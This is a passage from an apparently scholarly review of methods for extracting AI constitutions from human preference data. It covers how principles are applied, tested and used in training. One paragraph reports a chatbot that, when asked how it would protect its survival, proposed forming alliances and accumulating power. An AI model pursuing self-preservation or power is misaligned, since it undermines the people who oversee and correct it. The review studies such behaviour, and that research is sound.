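Pairs are most useful when competing explanations make different predictions about them, so picking the 500 at random would be wasteful. For the Lisbon click, the useful pairs would be those in which the answer that asks about the user's interests is the longer one. Even a few dozen would help distinguish a preference for questions from a preference for short answers.

In some cases the explanations may already exist. PRISM's participants wrote an average of 29 words about each conversation, including what was good, bad and missing. Neither Findeis and colleagues nor Bell and colleagues used these comments to derive their principles.

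### Comparing the two routes fairly

These figures can't show which route produces better principles for the money, because one group of participants wrote rules with ConstitutionMaker and different annotators made the choices that ICAI explained.

PRISM comes closer, because the same people stated their preferences and then rated answers. They said how important they found qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity, and after each conversation they said how much each quality had mattered to their choice of model. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two, though they caution that the topics, the models or the design of the task may explain this. Still, the result suggests that a constitution based on a person's stated preferences could differ a good deal from one based on her choices.

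A fair test would give each participant equal time on both methods. In 20 minutes, a participant could write about seven principles with ConstitutionMaker. If she needed 40 seconds for each choice, she could instead make 30 choices for ICAI to explain, more than the nine and 12 that Findeis and colleagues had for their personal constitutions. Half the participants should start with each task, because writing principles may affect later choices, and vice versa.

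The researchers would then need to check how well each list predicts choices they had set aside. They should also ask each participant which list better describes what she wants, without telling her where either came from. She should then try a chatbot that follows each list, in conversations she hasn't had before. Repeating the chatbot trial with a newer model would show which principles last. The total cost of each route should include computation and staff time as well as payments.

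With 100 participants, 90 minutes each and pay of £13.20 an hour, the first round would cost about £2,000 in payments.

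## Testing whether principles reproduce people's choices

When researchers test a constitution on choices that nobody used to write it, the score also depends on the model that applies the principles. Findeis and colleagues found that one list worked much better with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In June 2026, Clifford and colleagues measured how much of the result depends on things other than the wording of the principles.

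One model proposes principles, a voting model applies each principle to a pair of answers, and an executor uses the whole list to choose between the answers. A single language model can do all three jobs, but using a different model for any one of them can change the result.

Clifford and colleagues compared five executors:

- a judge model, which reads the user's request, both answers and the full list, and picks an answer
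- majority vote, which counts the principles' votes
- priority vote, which goes through the principles in a fixed order and follows the first that applies
- a decision tree, which learns from the training pairs which votes to check and in what order
- LightGBM, a program that adds up the results of many small trees

The last four use only the principles' votes, while the judge model may also consider things that aren't on the list.

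### Three votes and two results

Suppose a constitution has three principles, and the voting model applies them to the two Lisbon replies. Answer A is the short reply that asks about the user's interests, and answer B is the itinerary. The accuracy figures are invented.

| Select the response that... | Accuracy on past pairs | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| asks about interests before planning | 80% | A |
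| gives concrete details | 60% | B |
| is well organised | 60% | B |

B wins a majority vote two to one, but A wins a priority vote that starts with the most accurate principle. The constitution does not specify which method to use.

Neither method is always better. If the principles made their mistakes independently, and A and B were equally likely to win beforehand, the odds in favour of A would be

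$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 1.78$$

This gives A a 64% chance of being the person's choice, so the priority vote would be more accurate. If the other two principles were each 70% accurate, A's chance would fall to 42%, and majority vote would be more accurate. Detailed answers are often well organised too, so the second vote for B probably adds less than this calculation assumes.

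### Results on new choices

The researchers used 520 training pairs and 128 test pairs from AlpacaEval, and 800 training pairs and 400 test pairs each from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They ran the experiment with six models: DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. For each combination of dataset and model, they built a 30-principle constitution by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved the accuracy of the majority vote on the training pairs.

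They did this with ICAI and with an improved version, ICAI+. The table gives average reconstruction accuracy over the 18 combinations of dataset and model.

| Executor | ICAI, training pairs | ICAI, unseen pairs | ICAI+, training pairs | ICAI+, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 66.4% | 64.5% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% | 67.6% | 62.5% |
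| LightGBM | 68.8% | 61.3% | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| Decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 67.2% | 62.3% |

With ICAI's principles, majority vote reproduced people's choices better than the judge model on the training pairs but worse on unseen pairs. Testing only on the training pairs would therefore have led to choosing the method that did worse on new data.

Majority vote fell by almost nine points because the researchers had chosen the principles to suit it on the training pairs. With DeepSeek on AlpacaEval, half of the 30 principles applied to at most 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two of 520. The principles averaged 88% accuracy on the training pairs but 59% on the unseen ones. ICAI's usual 10% threshold would have removed most of these principles.

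In a separate comparison, the researchers ranked principles by ICAI's net votes instead. The judge model then beat majority vote on unseen pairs by 1.4 points, compared with 3.0 points under the other selection method. So some of the judge's advantage may come from how the researchers chose the principles.

### When the executors disagree

With ICAI's principles, the judge model and majority vote picked the same answer on 73.4% of unseen pairs. Each pair has only two answers, so when the two methods disagree, exactly one of them is right. Their agreement rate and individual accuracies are therefore enough to calculate how often each was right when they disagreed.

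| Share of unseen pairs | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.3% | 54.2% |
| Only the judge model right | 15.2% | 11.3% |
| Only majority vote right | 11.4% | 10.4% |
| Both wrong | 24.1% | 24.1% |

When the judge model and simple counting disagreed about ICAI's principles, the judge was right 57% of the time, so counting did better on many pairs despite the judge's overall lead. When they agreed, they were right 67% of the time. Clifford and colleagues suggest using the disagreements to find pairs or principles that a person should check before anyone trains a model on them.

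*From Structure to Validity* (2026) gives some reason to think that the method of combining criteria matters little. In its experiments, language models judged answers by a list of criteria. The researchers kept the criteria and the verdict on each one fixed, and changed only how they weighted and grouped the scores. No change consistently improved the results, and the researchers concluded that the design of the criteria matters more.

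In Clifford and colleagues' tests, LightGBM could learn to give some principles more weight than others, but it was hardly more accurate than majority vote. The two methods still disagreed on about one in five pairs when both used ICAI's principles. A developer who used each method to label training data would get labels of similar overall accuracy, but chatbots trained on the two sets might learn different habits.

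### Rewriting principles with counterexamples

Unlike ICAI, ICAI+ tests each candidate principle early and drops it if it does badly. In most of the set-ups, the steps were:

1. Apply the candidate to 20 or 50 pairs. Drop it if it covers too few of them, with a minimum of 2% or 4%, or if its accuracy is below 55%.
2. Keep testing survivors until they have been through 100 pairs, and accept those with an accuracy of at least 65%.
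3. Rewrite those in between, and put the new versions through the filter too.

To rewrite a principle, a language model reads some pairs that the principle got wrong and some that it got right. The model's instructions are to correct the mistakes without losing the successes, by adding conditions and exceptions or using more precise language. ICAI+ continues until it has 50 principles, and the researchers again chose 30 of them.

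On AlpacaEval, ICAI produced principles about professional language, bullet points and more specific hashtags. ICAI+ produced a principle favouring concrete details about features, except when the user wants a short or simple answer. Another principle, with a less sensible exception, favours accurate, actionable instructions unless their correctness is the main concern, in which case accuracy should come first.

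Exceptions like these could make extracted principles more like the conditional rules that ConstitutionMaker's users wrote, but the voting model may have trouble applying the exceptions. Its prompt template includes the two answers and the principles, but not the user's request. Unless the request was included with the answers, the voting model had to infer from the answers alone whether the user wanted a short one. The judge model's template does include the request, which may be one reason the two models still disagreed.

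The rewriting itself seems to help. Clifford and colleagues compared 12 rewritten principles with 12 that had passed the filter unchanged, and majority vote was significantly more accurate with the rewritten ones.

### Why the total score barely rose

Averaged over the 18 combinations, ICAI+ raised individual principles' coverage on unseen pairs from about 17% to 50% and their accuracy from about 60% to 62%. Yet the judge model's reconstruction accuracy rose by only one point.

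That gain came entirely from AlpacaEval, as the averages for each dataset show.

| Unseen pairs | Judge, ICAI | Judge, ICAI+ | Majority vote, ICAI | Majority vote, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 64.9% | 68.0% | 61.3% | 67.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | 60.5% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| PRISM | 68.2% | 67.8% | 63.5% | 66.6% |

Majority vote improved on all three datasets, probably because it had more votes to count. With 30 principles, an average pair gets about five votes at 17% coverage and about 15 at 50%. At 17% coverage, some pairs get no votes, and the researchers' rule picks answer A in a tie. The judge model had less to gain, since it could already judge quality on its own for pairs that the principles didn't cover.

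Majority vote scored 64.6%. If 15 principles were each right 62% of the time and made their mistakes independently, majority vote would score about 83%, so the principles must often be wrong about the same pairs. For example, principles favouring specific details, concrete examples and actionable steps will all vote for the longer answer when someone has chosen the shorter one.

Coverage and principle accuracy don't reveal this overlap, so they only partly show how useful a constitution is. The constitution's accuracy levelled off at about 20 to 30 principles, and on Chatbot Arena it fell beyond that point, as weaker principles began to outvote better ones.

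Any list of principles may be unable to explain many more of the choices, because people sometimes choose carelessly and two people can reasonably want different things from the same answer. The share of pairs that both executors got wrong stayed at 24%, but these figures don't show how much of that is noise and how much reflects preferences the principles missed.

### Why small trees can't count votes

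A decision tree can learn which principles matter, and readers can follow how it reaches a decision. But it was the least accurate method tested for applying the principles to unseen pairs, and Clifford and colleagues prove that a small tree can't reproduce majority vote.

Suppose there are $d$ principles, where $d$ is odd, and each votes A or B. There are $2^d$ possible combinations of votes, and A wins in half of them, or $2^{d-1}$. A tree checks one vote at a time until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, where it gives its answer. It can safely answer A only after finding $(d+1)/2$ votes for A, because otherwise all the unchecked votes might be for B. At most $(d-1)/2$ votes are then left unchecked, so one leaf can account for at most $2^{(d-1)/2}$ combinations. The number of leaves that answer A must therefore be at least

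$$\frac{2^{d-1}}{2^{(d-1)/2}} = 2^{(d-1)/2}$$

With 29 principles, the decision tree has 16,384 leaves. Each dataset had at most 800 training pairs, so the tree couldn't have learned what to predict at most of its leaves, and it is too large for anyone to read.

By contrast, a tree needs only 59 leaves to represent a priority vote over 29 principles. A small tree therefore tends to behave like a priority vote and rely on a few principles. With ICAI+'s principles, the tree agreed with priority vote on 95.5% of pairs. Relying on a few principles is a drawback if people's choices depend on many small considerations.

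### The same principle in another model

A principle is more useful if different models interpret it the same way. To test whether they do, the researchers took ten principles generated by each of the six models and had all six models apply them to the unseen pairs.

For ICAI's principles, two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both marked it as applicable, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ICAI+'s refined principles, agreement on votes rose to 73.0%, but agreement on whether a principle applied fell to 80.9%. The paper's abstract reports only 73% agreement on votes, which is closer to the ICAI+ result than to the ICAI one.

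However, when the same model applied the same principles again, its votes matched only 80.5% of the time, even though the researchers had set the randomness of its replies to zero. Two different models disagreed on about 28% of votes, compared with about 20% for one model run twice. Differences in how models understand a principle may therefore account for only about eight points of the disagreement between models.

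The size of the model also matters. DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with each other on 78% to 80% of votes, close to the average agreement between repeated runs of one model. GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest, agreed with the others on only 65% to 67%. A developer who tests principles on a very small model to save money may get misleading results.

Models disagree to a similar extent when they judge a single answer against a rule. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judge models agreed 75% to 83% of the time on whether a research report met a criterion. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models checked 5,000 answers against OpenAI's Model Spec, and pairs of them agreed on 68% to 77%. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of the answers, while o3 found them in 36%. The researchers read the disagreements and concluded that most came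 from different interpretations of the rules rather than mistakes.

Rewording principles can reduce disagreement between judge models when that is the goal. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) rewrote rules so that judges would disagree less about whether an answer complied. They also told the judge models how to interpret the rules, as legal conventions do for courts. Both changes made verdicts significantly more consistent on 5,000 real conversations. ICAI+ rewrites principles to match people's choices better, which may explain why it improved agreement between models so little.

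Different models also propose different principles. Clifford and colleagues compared two constitutions extracted from PRISM, one by DeepSeek and one by GPT-4o mini, because they scored almost the same on unseen pairs (65.7% and 66.0%). DeepSeek's principles include understanding the user's concern and considering relationships. GPT-4o mini's include giving cleaning steps, offering advice about cashflow and not mentioning failed recipes. These seem unlikely to explain two-thirds of the choices in a dataset about values and controversial subjects. GPT-4o mini probably made many of those choices by its own standards when it acted as the judge.

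### One rule at a time or all at once

Clifford and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the judge model and majority vote to how the judge combines principles. Another possible cause is that a model interprets a principle differently when it appears alongside others.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), using 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Six judge models checked 500 conversations for violations, first with the full list of rules and then with one rule at a time. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given all 57.

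This was typical. Depending on the model, verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules shifted significantly, almost always towards leniency. The models could combine verdicts well enough. When they had to judge every rule before judging the whole list, their final verdict nearly always followed from the others. But their verdicts on the individual rules differed from the ones they gave when they saw each rule separately.

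The overall verdict contradicted the separate ones in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of this increase would happen anyway, because a single violation was enough to fail the whole list. If a model wrongly found a violation 1% of the time for each rule, 57 separate checks would produce at least one false alarm in about 44% of conversations. The separate verdicts may also be wrong, and choosing between two answers is a different task, so these percentages don't carry over to ICAI. But they suggest that a judge model with 30 principles may not be applying them the way the voting model did.

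*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which others it assesses at the same time. The same may happen when ICAI's voting model handles several principles in one request.

Liao and colleagues found that asking judges to go through the rules one by one helped some models and made others worse. Training one judge to match its separate verdicts cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. They also had a model revise the rules to remove ambiguity. The two best revisions both added explicit priorities and exemptions. These revisions made about a fifth of the conversations consistent and 4% inconsistent. Extracted constitutions usually have no such priorities.

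### Controls for a fair test

A reconstruction score depends on both the constitution and the model that applies it. To measure how much the principles contribute, researchers need to change one while keeping the other fixed, and always test on unseen preference pairs.

The most important baseline is the same judge model without a constitution. In Findeis and colleagues' experiment on AlpacaEval's original choices, GPT-4o did better without one. When GPT-4o made up new principles for each pair without seeing any of the annotators' choices, it scored 69.0%, slightly more than the 68.5% it scored with the extracted constitutions.

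On the flipped choices, the made-up principles scored 30% and the extracted ones scored 66%. Findeis and colleagues therefore consider reconstruction most useful for testing preferences that differ from the judge model's own. Data from people with unusual but consistent tastes would be a better test than flipped choices.

Researchers should also report the result with an explicit executor, such as majority vote. If the judge model does much better, it may be using criteria that aren't on the list, or it may be better at resolving conflicts. With ICAI+'s principles the difference was 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error, so a developer could use a method that anyone can check and lose little accuracy. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) uses a more elaborate explicit executor. It turns a list of criteria into a graph that specifies how to combine them, instead of leaving this to a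 judge model's prompt.

Finally, a second model, preferably from another company, should apply the same principles. If the score falls sharply, the list may depend on how the first model interprets it. Repeating the test with the first model would show how much of the change is ordinary variation between runs.

Clifford and colleagues used unseen pairs, explicit executors and several models, but their tables don't include a judge without a constitution, so it is unclear how much of the judge models' 65.5% is due to the principles. Running that comparison on all 928 unseen pairs with all six models would have taken 5,568 more requests and cost less than $4 at the average prices they report.

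## Testing whether principles are acceptable and change a model's behaviour

A constitution can predict people's choices well even if they would reject some of its principles. ICAI's rule in favour of redundant answers is probably an example. A constitution that everybody likes can also have little effect on a model trained with it. Neither problem shows up in reconstruction accuracy, so researchers also have to ask people whether they accept the principles and check how a trained model behaves.

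In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues tested individual principles before and after training. They compared many principles with choices people had made, but didn't ask anyone to approve or reject a principle.

### Comparing 185 principles with people's choices

The researchers started with 495 items from five sources: Anthropic's 2022 constitution, a set of principles about the good of humanity, the material from Collective Constitutional AI, a psychological theory of basic human values, and a list of qualities that make online comments toxic or constructive. They dropped the public's constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI material because its creators had reworded what people wrote, and kept only the public statements that drew the most agreement or disagreement. This left 185 items. A language model turned each one into an instruction beginning "Choose the response that",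 and the researchers corrected about one in nine by hand.

They then sampled 1,800 conversations from five datasets, including PRISM and HH-RLHF, that recorded which of two answers people preferred. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, picked an answer in every conversation under every principle, for a total of 333,000 picks. On average across principles, the model picked the answer people had preferred 57.8% of the time.

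Individual principles scored only between 51.1% and 62.5%, and the best were about caregiving and putting loved ones first. These seem unlikely to explain people's choices between chatbot answers. Unlike ICAI's voting model, Llama had to pick an answer even when a principle was irrelevant to the conversation, and in those cases it probably picked the answer it rated higher overall. Forcing a choice also puts narrow rules at a disadvantage. A rule about being cautious with medical advice scored 51.3%, perhaps because few of the conversations were about medicine. On the helpfulness data, the highest score (68.5%) went to "Choose the response that provides the better answer", which contains no information about what people want.

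Kyrychenko and colleagues also found that positive principles, which say what an answer should contain, had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices than negative ones, which say what it should avoid. The difference in probability is smaller. If a negative principle had a 55% chance of picking the preferred answer, a positive one would have a chance of about 61%. Principles about actions, such as giving a reliable answer, did slightly better than principles about traits, such as being a reliable assistant.

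These figures come from comparing different principles, not two wordings of the same principle. Negative principles may have done worse because more of them were narrow prohibitions that seldom applied. To separate wording from content, the researchers would have needed matched pairs, such as "most reliable" and "least unreliable".

### Reducing the list

To shorten the list, the researchers drew a graph linking principles that tended to match or miss people's choices in the same conversations. The principles fell into six groups. Principles about ethics, freedoms and rights matched people's choices best, with odds 86% better than guessing. Those about neutrality, cautious content and cultural sensitivity did worst, with odds 39% better than guessing.

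The researchers kept a principle only if it wasn't redundant, had reasonably strong links to others, and nearly always stayed in the same group when they repeated the analysis on resampled data. This cut the 185 principles to 14. The method can also work without any human choices, because it requires only data on which principles lead a model to the same answers. However, it drops principles with weak links to the rest, so it could remove an unusual concern even if people cared about it a great deal.

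### What the trained models followed

The researchers used the same procedure to reduce the 58 principles in Anthropic's constitution to 15. They then trained two copies of a Llama-based model on 11,230 conversations from HH-RLHF, one with all 58 principles and one with the 15. Each copy answered 300 new requests. A separate Llama model compared these answers with the original model's on each of the 58 principles. The table shows how often it preferred the trained copy's answer, so 50% means no change.

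| Principle | Wording | Trained on 58 | Trained on 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid aggression | Negative | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| Be cautious with medical advice | Negative | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Keep content safe for children | Positive | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| Respect human rights | Positive | 34.3% | 30.7% |
| Be friendly | Positive | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| Put humanity first | Positive | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| Be ethically sensitive | Negative | 23.3% | 21.0% |
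| Average of all 58 | | 45.5% | 45.9% |

On average, training a model on the constitution made its answers fit the principles slightly worse. The pattern across principles was also nearly the reverse of the one in people's choices. Respect for human rights was among the principles that best matched people's choices about harmlessness, but the trained models did badly on it. They did well on medical caution, which had hardly matched people's choices at all. Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates were negative, and eight of the ten with the lowest were positive.

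Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow clear prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals, because they apply rules rigidly. But the model trained on the 15 principles won 63.3% of the time on the rule about medical advice, even though that rule wasn't among them. Both models lost about three-quarters of the time on the principles about humanity and ethical sensitivity, which were among the 15. Something else in the training seems to have mattered more than whether a model had trained on a principle.

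The answers in the dataset are one possible cause. Unlike the original Constitutional AI, this training had no rewriting step, so the principles could only be used to choose between two existing answers. If both were less friendly than what the original model would have written, training on a principle about friendliness would still have made the model less friendly.

The trained models nevertheless became safer. On a test of resisting attempts to get around safeguards, the original model scored 0.447, the model trained on 58 principles scored 0.580, and the one trained on 15 scored 0.679. The trained models also did better on a test of excessive caution, and their general knowledge and mathematics didn't get worse. A developer could therefore have concluded that the constitution worked by looking only at the safety tests, or that it failed by looking only at the principles.

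### One general principle or many

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a long list of principles is needed. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, they replaced the list with nine wordings of one idea, that an AI should do what is best for humanity. A judge model used these wordings to label 97,706 comparisons, and the researchers trained a reward model on the labels.

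A reward model trained on the general idea of the good of humanity was compared with one trained on principles written against five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power. The general model worked nearly as well for most of the traits. It did worst on answers in which an AI insists on having its own identity, preferring the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, perhaps because this trait has little obvious connection with the good of humanity. The general idea also worked only with the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters.

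When the researchers trained chatbots, the general idea covered a case that the original Constitutional AI's longer list had missed. Asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, the chatbot trained on the longer list suggested making alliances and building up its own power. A chatbot trained on the general idea and human judgments of helpfulness replied that its role was to serve humanity rather than to survive. Crowdworkers found this second chatbot just as helpful as the first and nearly as harmless. When it was trained without the human judgments, it became evasive.

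Kundu and colleagues concluded that specific principles still give finer control. They also saw a potentially huge problem in letting the model decide what is good for humanity, because its interpretation will depend on its training data and reflect a particular culture. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that such a bias is hard to detect before people start using the model. A general principle is therefore a poor substitute for derived ones. It may prevent harm that nobody thought to mention, but a model can't learn from it that PRISM's participants dislike both firm opinions and refusals to discuss a subject.

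### Recent evidence from trained models

Models don't always follow the rules their makers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge their own answers against their makers' rules. Anthropic's scored 0.816 out of 1, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. The rules differ, so the scores aren't a fair ranking of the companies, and newer models may do better. Flaws in the rules may also cause some failures. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* generated over 300,000 requests that set principles against each other, and found thousands of direct contradictions and ambiguities.

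The most direct evidence about derived principles comes from the Duke group that developed GCAI. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined principles from PRISM and GCAI, and used 125 of them to train five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They paired each training prompt with a random selection of principles rather than one fixed list. The models learned to write a draft, criticise it by those principles, and revise it if necessary. In the second stage of training, a judge model rewarded revisions that improved on the draft. It also compared the draft with the original model's answer, so that a model couldn't earn rewards by writing bad drafts and then fixing them.

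The researchers tested the models on 16 principles that came from the same sources but were not used in training. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the trained models' answers better in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with the original models, which had the same principles in their prompts. When the original models also received instructions to criticise and revise their answers, the trained models won 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons.

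Some of this advantage came from revising more often. When both versions revised, the two Olmo models won only 55.0% and 58.6% of the time, which could be due to chance, while the Tulu model won 82.9%. The trained models' answers were also about twice as long as those of the models told to revise, but controlling for length changed the win rates little.

A separate check with 162 people supports the judge's verdicts. In about 85% of comparisons, most annotators preferred the trained model's answer, while the judge preferred it in 91%. But all these answers came from the Tulu model, which had improved the most. The annotators also judged only which answer fitted the principles better, so their verdicts don't show that they approved of the principles.

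Average scores can hide rare failures, so the researchers scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, as in *Reflect* (2026), and counted a 1 or 2 as a violation. On the new principles, all five trained models had significantly fewer violations than the original models did with the principles in their prompts.

The trained Olmo model also beat a version trained with ordinary Constitutional AI in about 77% of comparisons. The test used principles that neither model had trained on, so it doesn't measure how well the Constitutional AI model followed the principles it was trained on. The new method is useful in practice because a developer can keep a derived principle in the prompt, where it can be deleted, and it will still have more effect than it would on an ordinary model.

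A model can also become more consistent with its principles if the principles change instead of its behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewarded agreement between the rules a model states for itself and its behaviour. Agreement improved whether the training changed the statements, the behaviour or both, and the improvement extended to kinds of request the model hadn't trained on. A high score could therefore mean that the model had learned to describe its existing habits accurately, whereas derived principles are supposed to keep people's wishes fixed and change the model to fit them.

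### Side effects of a principle

Training a model on one principle can change how it applies others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained models on one value at a time, using either preference pairs or examples written by a model. They then measured the effect on all 66, using situations in which a model had to choose between two values. If $a$ is how strongly the original model sided with a value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a'$ is the figure after training, the effect is

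$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

For example, if training on honesty raised a model's support for privacy from 0.4 to 0.7, the effect would be 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement. If support fell to 0.2, the effect would be −0.5.

Training usually strengthened the intended value, but its effect on another value was almost unrelated to how similar the two values' descriptions were (a correlation of 0.05). The best predictions used the model's internal activity as it applied each value, and their correlation with the measured effect was 0.45. So people who approve a principle after reading it can't know what else it will change, and neither can the developers until they test the model.

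The researchers left 17 of the 66 values out of the training on preference pairs because they couldn't find enough examples in six public datasets, including HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2. They wanted 4,000 pairs for each value, far more than extracting a principle takes, but the shortage still supports the argument that people's choices between answers contain little evidence about some of the things a constitution should cover.

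Tests that resemble the training material can also exaggerate how much a model has changed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports training a model on stories about well-behaved AI systems. The model did better on questions about similar stories, but in realistic conversations and tasks it behaved almost the same as a model trained on stories about badly behaved AI systems. The stories weren't written principles, but a model trained on a constitution also needs to be tested in realistic conversations and tasks.

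### Do people have settled views?

All of this assumes that people had preferences for the principles to capture, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often didn't. Survey research since the 1960s has found that people answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They also form opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. And they can understand the same word differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another.

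To look for this in data about AI, the researchers searched PRISM for similar exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of these, the exchanges were identical. One participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54.

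The researchers attribute 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real preference, and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. These figures cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that most of PRISM is noise.

Wording also affected how harmful people rated requests in the PluriHarms dataset, where 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between requests that meant the same thing. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version about maximising power output, but may not have recognised the danger in the second version. The 16.7% figure comes from only three such pairs of requests, which about 100 people rated.

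Random answers mostly weaken the evidence for extracted principles. If a principle matches 70% of real preferences and a fifth of the choices are random, its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%, and other principles lose accuracy in the same way. Answers that depend on wording or presentation are more dangerous because they follow a pattern, which ICAI could extract as if it were a value.

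New feedback can have this problem too. The man who disliked FoodBot's answer about pizzerias may have had no view on complete lists until he saw one in the menu of criticisms. Asking people directly about principles is probably even more prone to the problem, because it gives them less to react to. Almost anyone will agree that an AI should be respectful, including people who would disagree about whether a particular answer was respectful.

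### Replies and checks

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several replies, including that errors cancel out when enough people answer. The errors didn't seem to cancel out in PluriHarms, because less consistent people rated requests as less harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Removing these people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The scale may explain part of this, though, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

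In response to another objection, that people weren't paying attention, the researchers say that inconsistencies remained among people who had passed attention checks, and varied with the subject and wording. They concede that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that nobody knows how common the problem is or how much it harms the finished models. Some preferences are also real but depend on circumstances, and discarding those as noise would be a mistake.

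They propose several checks, which a developer could apply to choices between answers or to the principles themselves.

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Ask the same question again on another day | People who have no settled view |
| Ask it in different words | Answers that depend on the wording |
| Change the order of the options | Careless answers |
| Compare how different groups answer several questions about one idea | Groups that understand the words differently |

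The first three checks can't detect when someone understands a word differently, because a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass them. Interviews can help detect this. Researchers could repeat only a small share of the questions to keep costs down.

These checks would have been useful in the GCAI surveys. Bell and colleagues asked people whether each principle would stay relevant over time, but not whether they still agreed with it a week later. A developer could also ask the woman planning her Lisbon trip whether a chatbot should "ask about interests before giving an itinerary", and later whether it should "give an itinerary straight away". If she said yes to both, her approval of the first would be weak evidence of what she wants. If she said yes only to the first but then chose an immediate itinerary for a city she knew well, the rule would need an exception.

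It is less clear what to do with people who fail. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding answers that reflect no preference, or giving them less weight. They found that people's demographics and political views hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so filtering the answers this way might not silence any particular group. But in PluriHarms it would have produced stricter judgments of harm. The researchers also haven't tested whether models trained on the filtered data would be better.
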